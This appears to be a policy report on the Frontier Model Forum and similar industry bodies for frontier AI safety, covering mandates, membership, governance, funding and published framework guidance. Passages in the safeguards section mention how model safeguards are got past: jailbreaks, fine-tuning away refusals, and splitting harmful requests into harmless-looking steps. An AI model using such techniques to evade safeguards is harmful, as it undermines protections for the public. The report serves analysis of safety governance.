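# Industry bodies for frontier AI safety: their mandates, programmes and results

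## What industry bodies for frontier AI safety are and what they promise

An industry body for frontier AI safety is an organisation through which the companies building the most capable AI systems work together on the dangers of those systems. The companies set it up, fund it and govern it. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026).

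"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them, so the models it covers change as better ones come out. A body's mandate is what its founding or governing documents commit it to do. A programme is staffed, funded and repeated work to carry out that mandate. For example, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has a mandate to advance the science of AI safety, and one programme under it is the AI Safety Fund, a fund of about $12 million for research grants. A body can hold a mandate for years while doing very little work to carry it out.

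A frontier AI framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it applies if it finds them. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its executive director calls these frameworks "a new risk management instrument" for the most severe risks. The Forum reported in August 2024 that every member had signed a commitment at the AI Seoul Summit that May to publish its own framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

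### Why rivals would cooperate

The best-studied precedent comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a deadly cloud of methyl isocyanate gas. After accidents of this kind, the share prices of other companies with related operations fell within days, according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, and every firm faced the threat of new regulation no matter who was at fault. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, describe this as a kind of commons that any one firm can damage at the others' expense. In data on the US chemical industry, they found that the spillover from accidents grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had formed a self-regulatory institution. Baniak and Grajzl cite two more cases from earlier work, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident,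 in which one firm's missteps at one facility hurt the reputation of the whole power industry. An AI developer plausibly has the same stake in its competitors' carefulness, but this is an argument by analogy, since these studies measured chemical firms.

Safety knowledge also differs from most of what companies compete over, because one company can use it without leaving less for others. For example, any number of developers can run the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that the group SecureBio wrote to find out whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Sharing has limits, however, because some findings would help an attacker and others would reveal how a company builds its models. An FMF brief of March 2025 therefore sorts the results of biological tests into those fit for the public, those for trusted experts only and those to keep private.

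Competition can also discourage safety work. Suppose two companies are each considering two extra months of tests before a release, and both would be content if both waited. If only one waits, the other gains two months of sales and attention, so each has a reason to skip the tests whatever it expects the other to do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that competition could lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they themselves would like, and that the way out is for each to act responsibly "with the understanding that others will do likewise". A joint body is one place where companies could reach that understanding.

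In July 2026, three years after the FMF was founded, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist. The statement concerns the speed of automated AI research, which the FMF's mandate has never covered.

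### Why the same motives can protect the members instead

Companies can satisfy each of these motives without becoming safer. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in 1989 in response to bad public opinion. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, reports that the companies hoped to improve their reputation by dealing with environmental and safety concerns voluntarily. Companies can improve their reputation by having fewer accidents or by persuading investors and the public that the industry has the risks under control. Either could reduce the spillover that Barnett and King measured.

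Agreement among competing developers on how much care to take may also do little to make the race between them safer, because they can agree to take very little. Each can then defend itself by pointing to common practice. And if an accident at any one company brings the threat of regulation for all of them, a body that makes regulation look unnecessary is worth its fees to members even if they don't change how they work.

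On the day the FMF launched, Confino described it in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* as possibly the first true AI lobby, and asked Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, about it. Fagan expected lawmakers to be cautious about the new body but to use it anyway, because companies know how they built their systems and regulators "will always be behind". He said it was up to policymakers to prevent undue influence. The FMF says it does not lobby and that its goal is "to inform and educate". Fagan counts any attempt to influence policymaking as potential lobbying, so he and the FMF may disagree mostly about what counts as lobbying.

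Outside checks are one sign that an industry body is useful rather than protective of its members. More successful self-regulation programmes often have third parties verify that members comply, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. The exact wording of a body's mandate therefore deserves some attention, because it determines what there would be to verify.

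### The founding of the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) came out of a promise to the US government. On 21 July 2023 seven companies accepted voluntary commitments that the White House had coordinated, which are reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. In the second, they promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared standards and for information about emerging risks. Four of them announced the FMF five days later. According to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, this lent weight to the commitments, although Amazon, Meta and Inflection had also made them and were not in the forum.

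Anthropic (2023) and the other founders published a joint launch text on 26 July that gave the new body four objectives: to advance safety research; to identify best practices; to share knowledge about risks with governments, academics and civil society; and to support applications that "help meet society's greatest challenges". The fourth follows the eighth White House commitment almost word for word, including the examples of climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats.

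In the White House text, the companies committed to "develop, advance, and adopt" shared standards. The founders' text gives the FMF the objective of identifying best practices, but leaves out adoption. The FMF could therefore meet that objective even if its members adopted none of the practices and so fell short of their White House commitment.

### How the promises changed

By September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had cut the list on its mission page to three aims. Two years later it called them "core mandates": to "identify best practices and support standards development for frontier AI safety and security", to "advance the science of frontier AI safety and security", and to "facilitate information sharing" on the same subjects among government, academia, civil society and industry.

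| | Launch text, July 2023 | Mission page, September 2024 | Mission page, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Identify best practices for development and deployment | Identify them and support standards for safety | The same, for safety and security |
| Research | Advance safety research; enable independent, standardised evaluations | Advance "independent research and science" | Advance "the science" |
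| Information | Share knowledge about "trust and safety risks" | Facilitate sharing about safety | Facilitate sharing about safety and security |
| Useful applications | Support them | Absent | Absent |
| Risks in view | "A wide range of potential risks" | Public safety and critical infrastructure | Public safety and security, including CBRN and advanced cyber threats |
| Advisory board | Planned | Still planned | Absent |

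Losing the fourth objective probably made little difference, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to build applications that people want and do not need a joint body to encourage them.

Adding "security" expanded the FMF's stated mandate more than its actual work. In this field the word largely means protecting models from theft and tampering, and the FMF already had a group working on that in summer 2024, when its mission page still referred only to safety.

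The narrowing of scope matters more. "Trust and safety" is the technology industry's usual name for work against all kinds of abuse, including fraud and harassment, and the launch text promised attention to a wide range of risks. The current mission page concentrates on significant risks to public safety and security. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyber threats, though the word "including" leaves some room for others. The annual report adds model autonomy, meaning a model's capacity to act without human direction, to the capabilities that members exchange information about. None of the three mandates covers bias, privacy or the effects of AI on society, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, in a copy of June 2025, requires applicants to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose "both public safety and societal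 risks".

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has removed the phrase "independent research" from its mission page but kept it on its home page, where the second mandate is to "advance science and independent research". The reason is unclear, and it may just be untidy editing. But the removal coincides with a change in who runs the AI Safety Fund. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the FMF has managed the money directly since then.

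The founders of the Frontier Model Forum said in July 2023 that they would establish an advisory board "over the coming months". The Forum's website still used those words in May 2024. That September, the Forum said the board would be global and have members from academia and civil society. In September 2026, its mission page did not mention the board.

### What counts as a frontier model

The founders' first definition had a logical flaw. It covered large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", and membership was open to organisations that develop *and deploy* such models. Taken literally, the definition excluded every model already on the market, since no existing model can exceed the best existing models. The White House commitments had a similar scope, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that they did not apply to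 systems only as capable as GPT-4, the best general-purpose model of the day.

The FMF had replaced this definition by September 2024. For membership purposes, it now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". Models can be compared on ordinary performance benchmarks or on tests for high-risk capabilities. A developer seven months behind the leader still qualifies, because the leader's newest model has not been out long enough to be included in the comparison. A model stops qualifying once a better one has been widely deployed for a year.

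This definition is deliberately broader than "state of the art", which at any moment might describe only one or two companies' products. The FMF says it wants to include more organisations that can contribute to its work. The definition therefore determines who may join and has no direct bearing on which models are dangerous. Legislators have needed a firmer definition. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts the FMF's label, which shifts as models advance, with laws that set a fixed threshold for the computation used in training, at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. Under those laws, a model's position relative to the threshold does not change as its competitors advance.

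### Testing a mandate

Anyone founding or judging such a body can check whether each mandate names a product, a recipient, a date and a person responsible. If a mandate names none of these, nobody can show whether the body has fulfilled it. This test is a little harsh on founding documents, which are written to last and reasonably leave the details to annual plans. But any details missing from the mandate have to be in the programme.

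The FMF's first mandate names a rough kind of product, best practices, but no recipient or date, and "support standards development" does not commit the FMF to producing a standard. The programme under this mandate is more definite. The annual report lists nine issue briefs and four technical reports, on subjects such as biosafety thresholds and third-party assessments. A few have an obvious audience, such as the November 2024 brief for cybersecurity professionals who want to use AI in defence, but for most it is unclear who should do anything differently after reading them.

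The launch text was more specific than "advance the science", which names no product, recipient or date. It promised a strong initial focus, in the coming year, on a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks for frontier models. The annual report of December 2025 does not mention such a library, but it describes individual tests that the AI Safety Fund paid for. The virology test is available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, while a second set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats was still awaiting a review of whether it would be dangerous to publish.

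The information-sharing mandate names four groups of recipients but does not specify what they will receive or when. This has allowed the FMF to apply the term to very different activities. In August 2024 it listed its talks, publications and summit attendance as information sharing, which amounted to telling other people about its work. In March 2025 its member firms signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. All the parties to that agreement are companies. For government, academia and civil society, the FMF has so far stated an aim to refine the arrangement "over time" in a way that supports wider collaboration.

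None of the three mandates names a person responsible for it. The mission page lists Chris Meserole as executive director, under a board of company representatives, so responsibility for all three rests with him and the board.

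## Choosing the form, the members, the board and the money

If a mandate doesn't specify the recipient, the date or the person responsible, whoever controls the body decides. Founders determine who has that control when they choose a legal form, set membership conditions, allocate board seats and decide who pays. They can change these terms later, but usually only with the consent of the people who gained from the original arrangement.

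### The forms open to founders

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a closed association. Only companies that develop or deploy frontier models can join, and their employees make up the board. A few companies with similar problems can agree on a text fairly quickly. They can also share information they would never make public, such as an unpatched way around a model's safeguards. But no one involved has a reason to object if they all agree to do too little.

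In 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that includes civil society groups as well as companies. They promised corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on its board. Guidance that a civil liberties group helped to write is more credible to outsiders than guidance from companies alone. But a company is unlikely to describe an unpatched weakness in front of campaigners and news organisations, and membership does not guarantee civil society groups any influence over the companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change the member companies' attitude.

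An open technical consortium works best when the product is something outsiders should inspect and use. MLCommons, which grew out of a project to measure the speed of machine-learning hardware, released AILuminate, a safety benchmark, in December 2024. It scores a chat model's answers to prompts in twelve hazard categories. The Coalition for Secure AI, which started in 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS, develops guidance and tools for protecting AI systems from attack. Open work allows outsiders to find mistakes, but it is poorly suited to confidential information, and no company has to use the result.

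China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, founded in 2017, is close to the state. A research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs its secretariat. In December 2024 the alliance published safety commitments, which DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and other companies signed. Companies have good reason to sign when a ministry backs the request, and officials can later turn a voluntary promise into a rule. But close ties to the government also make it harder for members to disagree with it in public, and for foreign companies to trust the alliance with sensitive findings.

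| Body | Purpose | Who takes part | Who steers it | Main safety product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Manage severe risks from frontier AI | Frontier developers | A board of members' employees | Briefs, technical reports and a private information-sharing agreement |
| Partnership on AI | Responsible AI in general | Companies, charities, universities, media | A board with equal corporate and non-corporate representation, as promised in 2016 | Guidance on deploying foundation models safely (2023) |
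| MLCommons | Shared measurements of AI systems | Companies and academics | A board, with working groups that build the benchmarks | AILuminate (2024) |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Security of AI systems | Sponsor companies and outside contributors | A governing board and a technical steering committee | Open guidance and tools |
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Development of China's AI industry | Chinese companies and research institutes | A secretariat in a state research institute | Safety commitments (2024) |

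Another form of industry body would add enforceable rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies have modelled their planned body on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers.

Founders can use different forms for different purposes. Google and Microsoft helped to start the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the Partnership on AI and the Coalition for Secure AI. The FMF promised in its launch material to "support and engage with" the Partnership on AI and MLCommons. A closed association suits the FMF's third mandate best, because companies share information about threats more freely in a small group. It suits the first mandate less well, because the six companies still have to persuade everybody else to accept practices they wrote for themselves.

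### What a company must show to join

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has three membership criteria: the ability to build or run frontier models, a track record of safety, and an intention to contribute. It set out the evidence for each on its membership page.

To meet the first requirement, a company must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop *or* deploy frontier models at scale. The launch text required both. Under the later wording, a cloud company that mainly runs other developers' models could qualify.

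The safety criterion asks for more:

- The company must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them.
- It must provide evidence that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, through processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".
- It must provide evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of the effects of frontier AI on society.

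A company must show that it intends to contribute by committing to take part in workshops and other activities, and to fund the FMF's safety work for at least three years.

Anyone can check whether a company has published guidelines. The other criteria are harder to check from outside, because applicants must provide evidence but need not publish it. Some criteria are also fairly easy to meet. For example, an applicant must show that its review process could delay a release, but not that it ever has. The published criteria cover only entry, with no periodic review and no procedure for removing a member that stops meeting them.

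Still, the membership criteria give the FMF some influence over companies that want to join, though little over those that already have. A company with no written safety policy would have to produce one before joining and accept in principle that a safety review can delay a product.

### Who the members are now

The FMF's six members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director listed them in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives and said that all six were party to the FMF's information-sharing agreement (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

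In August 2026, however, the Frontier Model Forum's home page named only its four founders. Taken alone, this might suggest that Amazon and Meta had left over the summer.

Amazon has almost certainly not left the Frontier Model Forum, although the Forum's home page omits it. Hart Rossman, Amazon's vice-president for cloud security, supplied a statement for the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. He wrote that Amazon had contributed to the framework, which rates jailbreaks (reproducible techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), and that it looked forward to "continued collaboration". The home page probably still shows an old list of founders.

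Meta's membership is less certain. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied statements for the jailbreak framework, but Meta did not. A company can skip a press release for many reasons, and neither Meta nor the FMF has announced a departure. The FMF therefore probably has six members, though Meta's membership is confirmed only up to June 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, the same number as in May 2024, when it announced that Amazon and Meta were joining. No new member had joined two years later, despite the forum's broad definition of a frontier model.

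### Who is outside, and why it matters

All six members are American companies. Elon Musk's xAI is the most prominent American developer outside the FMF. In July 2026 TechCentral, a South African technology news site, described xAI as the only major frontier lab that does not belong to the FMF. That is true only if Chinese developers are excluded, and in the same article TechCentral described two of them, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, as approaching frontier-class capabilities.

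It is hard to see how the FMF could admit a Chinese company, even though its membership criteria do not restrict nationality. In his testimony, Meserole described adversarial distillation, the large-scale and unauthorised training of a model on another company's outputs, as a way for foreign rivals to catch up, and he cited accusations that DeepSeek did this to American models. Members are unlikely to discuss their defences with a company they suspect of attacking them. Meserole also asked the government to clarify what companies may share under export-control law, which suggests that members are unsure what they may share even with each other.

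The absences matter least for the FMF's mandate to advance the science. Anyone can read its technical reports, and a published test works as well on an outsider's model as on a member's. But if xAI or Zhipu has found a better way to measure a dangerous capability, or has seen a safeguard fail, the FMF's working groups don't get that knowledge.

The problem is larger for best practice. If the six members agree on a safeguard that makes their models refuse to help with a certain kind of cyberattack, an attacker can still use a capable model from a company that never agreed to it. The safeguard also puts the members at a disadvantage to that company, which renews the pressure to cut safety work. The FMF was supposed to relieve that pressure. Open releases make this worse. According to TechCentral, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie argues that security comes from broad access, and he released his company's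 latest model as open source. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall them.

Information sharing suffers most from xAI's absence. If a member discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, it can warn the other five members through the FMF's private channel. The warning doesn't reach xAI, whose models may have the same weakness. If xAI discovers such a jailbreak, it has to contact the members directly to warn them.

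Governments can fill part of this gap. In May 2026 xAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them. The centre therefore deals with every major American developer, which the FMF does not. But each agreement is between one company and the government, so a company's warning would reach the others only if an official decided to pass it on. The agreements also leave out the Chinese developers.

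One argument for closed membership is that a smaller group shares more. This is plausible, especially for security flaws, and members might soon stop exchanging confidential information if the forum admitted every developer. But it supports limiting access to one private channel more than limiting membership of the whole organisation. The FMF could let non-members help write best practice without showing them vulnerabilities.

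### A board of company staff

Each voting member appoints one director, according to the FMF's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which is reproduced on the website Siviq. The FMF also reported on the return that no board decisions need approval from members or anyone else outside the board. The companies therefore exercise their control through the directors they appoint.

The Frontier Model Forum listed six directors in its annual report of December 2025:

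| Company | Director | Job title at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
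| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six have "policy" or "affairs" in their titles, and none has a title that suggests they run a research laboratory or a security team. People in such roles are well placed to say what their company can agree to in public, but they may be less able to promise that its engineers will change a test or postpone a launch. The FMF gets its technical knowledge elsewhere, for example from a working group of internal and external biosafety experts that it convened every two months.

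Board work is also a small part of the company directors' jobs. The return for the first year lists each of them as working an average of one hour a week, without pay from the FMF, while Meserole worked full time. In an organisation like this, the staff probably provide much of the everyday direction, and the board sets limits on what they can do.

The tax return also lists five voting members of the governing body, four of them as independent. On this form, a director is independent if they receive no significant pay from the organisation and have no reportable dealings with it, so someone who works for a member company can qualify. No director in the published lists comes from a university, a charity or a government, which directly affects how far the public can trust the FMF to judge its own members.

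The FMF also reported in the return that it had a conflict-of-interest policy but no whistleblower policy, and that no independent accountant had audited its accounts. It was then a new organisation with almost no staff, so these arrangements may well have changed since.

### Legal status and the rule against lobbying

The FMF is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Their purpose is to promote the common interests of a line of business. Most American charities come under section 501(c)(3), which requires a charitable purpose and limits lobbying.

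A 501(c)(6) body may lobby without limit, so the FMF's policy against lobbying is its own choice, and its board could presumably reverse it. In its first-year accounts, the FMF ticked the box for organisations whose only lobbying was in-house and cost $2,000 or less, which is consistent with the policy. Each member remains free to lobby under its own name.

Legislators who hear that the FMF does not lobby should still expect its policy advice to suit its members. Meserole told Congress that he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information-sharing channels, including the FMF's, instead of creating entirely new ones, and give companies clearer guidance on antitrust law. There is a decent case for both recommendations, and US lobbying law exempts public testimony to a committee.

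### What the money can pay for

The Frontier Model Forum relies on fees from its members. Its annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for FY2024 and $3 million for FY2025.

The FMF does not publish its fee, but the figures fit a flat rate of $500,000 a year. At that rate, the four founders would pay $2 million in total, and six members would pay $3 million. The FMF was also owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024, which could be one member's unpaid bill. If the fee is flat, no member can claim more influence because it pays more, but the FMF would lose a sixth of its income if one of the six left at the end of its three-year commitment.

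The annual report divides spending as follows:

| | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 55% | 61% |
| Administration | 42% | 35% |
| Development | 3% | 4% |

"Development" here seems to mean recruiting members and raising money. These are shares of what the FMF spent, which can be much less than what it received. The tax return for the year to June 2024 shows income of $2,001,096, nearly all of it membership dues, and spending of $1,026,420. The FMF called this year FY2023 on the return, but it is probably the annual report's FY2024, since the income matches. If so, programmes cost about $565,000 that year, administration $431,000 and development $31,000. The remaining income, almost $975,000, stayed in reserve.

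Organisations normally spend a high share of their money on administration in their first year. The FMF hired Meserole in October 2023 and could not hire anyone else until March 2024. It spent $401,888 on pay and benefits, $202,278 on lawyers, $165,105 on advertising and $73,882 on travel. It made no grants, because the AI Safety Fund's money was separate.

The FMF has not given a total for its FY2025 spending. If it spent everything it took in, programmes received about $1.83 million, administration $1.05 million and development $120,000.

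The FMF could afford roughly four to eight staff on $3 million. Meserole's pay came to $288,172 for about nine months, or somewhat under $400,000 a year. Suppose each further specialist costs $250,000 a year with taxes and benefits. If pay takes 39% of spending, as it did in the first year, $3 million would cover Meserole and three others. If pay takes 70%, which is more typical of an organisation that mostly produces reports, it would cover him and six or seven others.

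Those people would have to cover four workstreams (biology, cyber, the security of AI systems, and frontier AI frameworks), run the information-sharing channel and, since June 2025, manage the AI Safety Fund, which is roughly one person for each job. A staff of this size can convene experts, edit what they write and keep a confidential channel running, but it can't independently test the models of six large companies. Most of the technical work must come from the members' own employees. Their time does not appear in the accounts, so the FMF's real resources are larger than $3 million, but each member can withdraw its contribution whenever its engineers are busy.

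A founder who wanted a more independent body could ask for larger fees, paid several years in advance. The three-year commitment adds some independence, as does the reserve, which at the end of the first year could have covered nearly another year of spending at the same rate.

### The advisory board that did not appear

In July 2023, the FMF's founders promised an advisory board that would have given outsiders a formal role. Its members were to bring "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" and help guide strategy. The FMF repeated the promise when it named Meserole director that October, as Reuters (2023) reported.

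The advisory board was almost certainly never formed. The annual report of December 2025 names the six company directors but no advisers. The Forum's list of announcements from late 2023 to February 2026 includes new members, research grants and the information-sharing agreement, but no advisory board. The mission page no longer mentions the plan to form one.

The founders may have concluded that an advisory board wasn't worth the trouble. Its members would need confidential information to give useful advice, and they might resign in public protest if the companies ignored them. For the public, that possibility is a large part of a board's value. An adviser with a fixed seat can also ask why a topic is missing from the agenda, while an expert whom the staff invite to a working group mostly answers the questions already on it.

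The FMF now takes outside advice one project at a time. It has asked experts and organisations to comment on its jailbreak framework, and it will review the comments "in consultation with our members" before deciding what to change.

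## Writing best practice from what member companies do

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) carries out its best-practice mandate mainly by documenting how its members already handle severe risks. It calls the shorter documents issue briefs and the longer ones technical reports. The documents aren't binding, so they matter only if companies, regulators or standards bodies choose to use them.

### From a workstream to a published brief

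The work starts in one of the FMF's four workstreams, such as biology or cyber. None is devoted to nuclear risk, although the FMF published a research update on nuclear security in January 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) then holds expert meetings. Its regular biology meetings covered threat models (accounts of who might attack and how), tests, thresholds and safeguards, and contributed to three issue briefs. The FMF's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) drew on expert discussions among its member firms. Outsiders can comment on a technical report by email, but only after the FMF has published it.

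The next step is to find what the companies have in common. For its biology and cyber thresholds, the FMF compared the members' published frameworks and picked out what recurred. Where experts disagree, the more cautious position can win by default, because objectors can block a recommendation that needs consensus even when many others support it. For example, many experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for a biological test, perhaps with extra training or software tools. The group did not reach sufficient consensus, so the FMF's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* limits that information to trusted experts.

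Reviewers then look for details that could help an attacker. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, all cyber material goes through "rigorous expert review" before publication. This is sensible, but when a published passage is vague, readers can't tell whether reviewers removed a dangerous detail or the companies disagreed.

### What the FMF has published

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, in a copy of 10 September 2026, gives these totals:

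| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 10 September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue briefs | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Technical reports | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Research updates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Public comments to government | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 29 |

The table leaves out news posts and congressional testimony. The only brief from 2023, when the FMF had almost no staff, explained red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

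The FMF has published unevenly, with four technical reports between April and August 2025 and then no brief or report for almost six months. Its six briefs from 2026 cover a wider range of subjects than the earlier ones, including tests in several languages, the security of AI agents, and information sharing and incident reporting.

### What the framework series asks of a company

The largest group of publications explains how to write and use a frontier AI framework. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published a brief on the components of a framework in November 2024. A company that followed these publications would choose which risks to cover, set thresholds, test its models, add safeguards where the tests call for them, and perhaps ask outsiders to check the work. The FMF's cyber report lists much the same steps and adds risk governance, which includes who in the company decides whether to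 go ahead, but no publication covers governance alone.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF)'s *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four criteria for including a risk in a framework. The model must add to the danger from existing tools. The harm must be severe and large in scale, such as economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. There must be a credible path to that harm, and the harm must be fast or irreversible. Every member's framework covers at least two of three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour such as a model automating AI research. The FMF presents this as a survey of common practice, so a company that covered only two areas would not go against it.

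**Setting thresholds.** All frameworks set thresholds in advance, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the company adds safeguards and checks the remaining risk against a second threshold, which determines whether the risk is acceptable for deployment or further training. The Forum does not say how much remaining risk is too much.

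It also leaves open what a company should compare its model with. A company can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, or measure only what its model adds to the tools available now. Comparing only with current tools can hide a gradual rise in danger, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each new model makes a successful attack 5% more likely than existing tools do, and companies act only at 10%. No release would trigger action, but after five of them an attack would be about 28% more likely than at the start (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). A fixed baseline would reveal the total increase, but a company that used one might have to restrict a model while its competitors sold the same capability without restrictions.

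By June 2025, several members' frameworks took account of what competitors did. OpenAI's allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable system without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI confirmed that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change and stayed more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had a similar clause. Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A reliable account of what other companies do helps members apply these clauses, and a joint body is well placed to write one.

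**Testing capabilities.** In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the methods become more demanding as a model becomes more capable:

- In a relative capability assessment, the company runs standard benchmarks. If the new model scores consistently below an older one that the company considers safe, it can usually stop there.
- In a bottleneck assessment, it tests for particular skills that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique.
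- In a threat simulation assessment, it asks novices to carry out a simulation of a large part of an attack, with and without the model, and measures how much the model improves their success rate.

The FMF calls this a snapshot of current practice and accepts that any method which rigorously links evidence to conclusions "may be equally valid". It also recommends some separation between the people who test a model and those who develop it, and clear accountability for the decisions that follow.

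**Adding safeguards.** The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the controls that members use or are researching, along with their known limitations, and its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classifies safeguards against biological misuse. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs with a second model, or restrict who may use it. The Forum's cyber report acknowledges that these safeguards can fail. Further training can undo a model's refusals, and an attacker can split a harmful request into steps that each look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A company therefore needs to know how well a safeguard must work before it releases a model, but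 the Forum does not require any particular success rate or combination of safeguards.

The advice is most tentative in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outside assessors can check a company's own tests, try different ones, or supply expertise that the company lacks. They might rerun only the tests whose results were surprising or close to a threshold. But the FMF recommends all this "where appropriate" and says that it describes practices "rather than prescribed standards". Its members are the companies that these assessors would examine, so they have an interest in deciding for themselves when to use them. The FMF also planned a follow-on publication to connect its terms with those of existing testing standards, but thirteen months later its publications list had no title that fits.

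The February 2026 report applies the whole series to cyber risk and is somewhat firmer about procedure. Under its recommendations, companies "should articulate clear kill chains" (the steps that an attacker must complete), base threshold decisions on several tests, and keep checking their safeguards after release. The report does not specify what result should stop a release.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a consensus on two cyber thresholds: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a complete attack without human help. But its January 2026 table of members' thresholds only weakly supports a consensus on the first. Microsoft refers to low-skilled attackers and Amazon to moderately skilled ones, while the thresholds quoted for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI don't mention the attacker's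 skill. Automation appears more often, although Google DeepMind's quoted threshold refers only to "uplift", the extra help that a model gives an attacker.

### A biological test result, step by step

The biology briefs are the most developed part of the programme, and a made-up example shows how they fit together. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model it has trained could help a novice make a biological weapon. It writes 200 private questions about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. The model answers 120 correctly, and trained biologists average 70.

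The company can first classify its test with the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of December 2024, which sorts tests by method and by what they measure. The methods are benchmark evaluations, such as sets of questions; red-team exercises, in which experts try to draw harmful help out of the model; and controlled studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Tests can measure general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, or the ability to automate the work. The company's set of questions is a benchmark evaluation of hazardous biological knowledge.

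The FMF divides that last category into six stages of an attack: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and "amplify", which means increasing the harm, for example with a disinformation campaign. Laboratory troubleshooting belongs mostly to the build stage, so the company can see that it has tested only one stage, with one method. It has no evidence on whether the model would help someone obtain materials.

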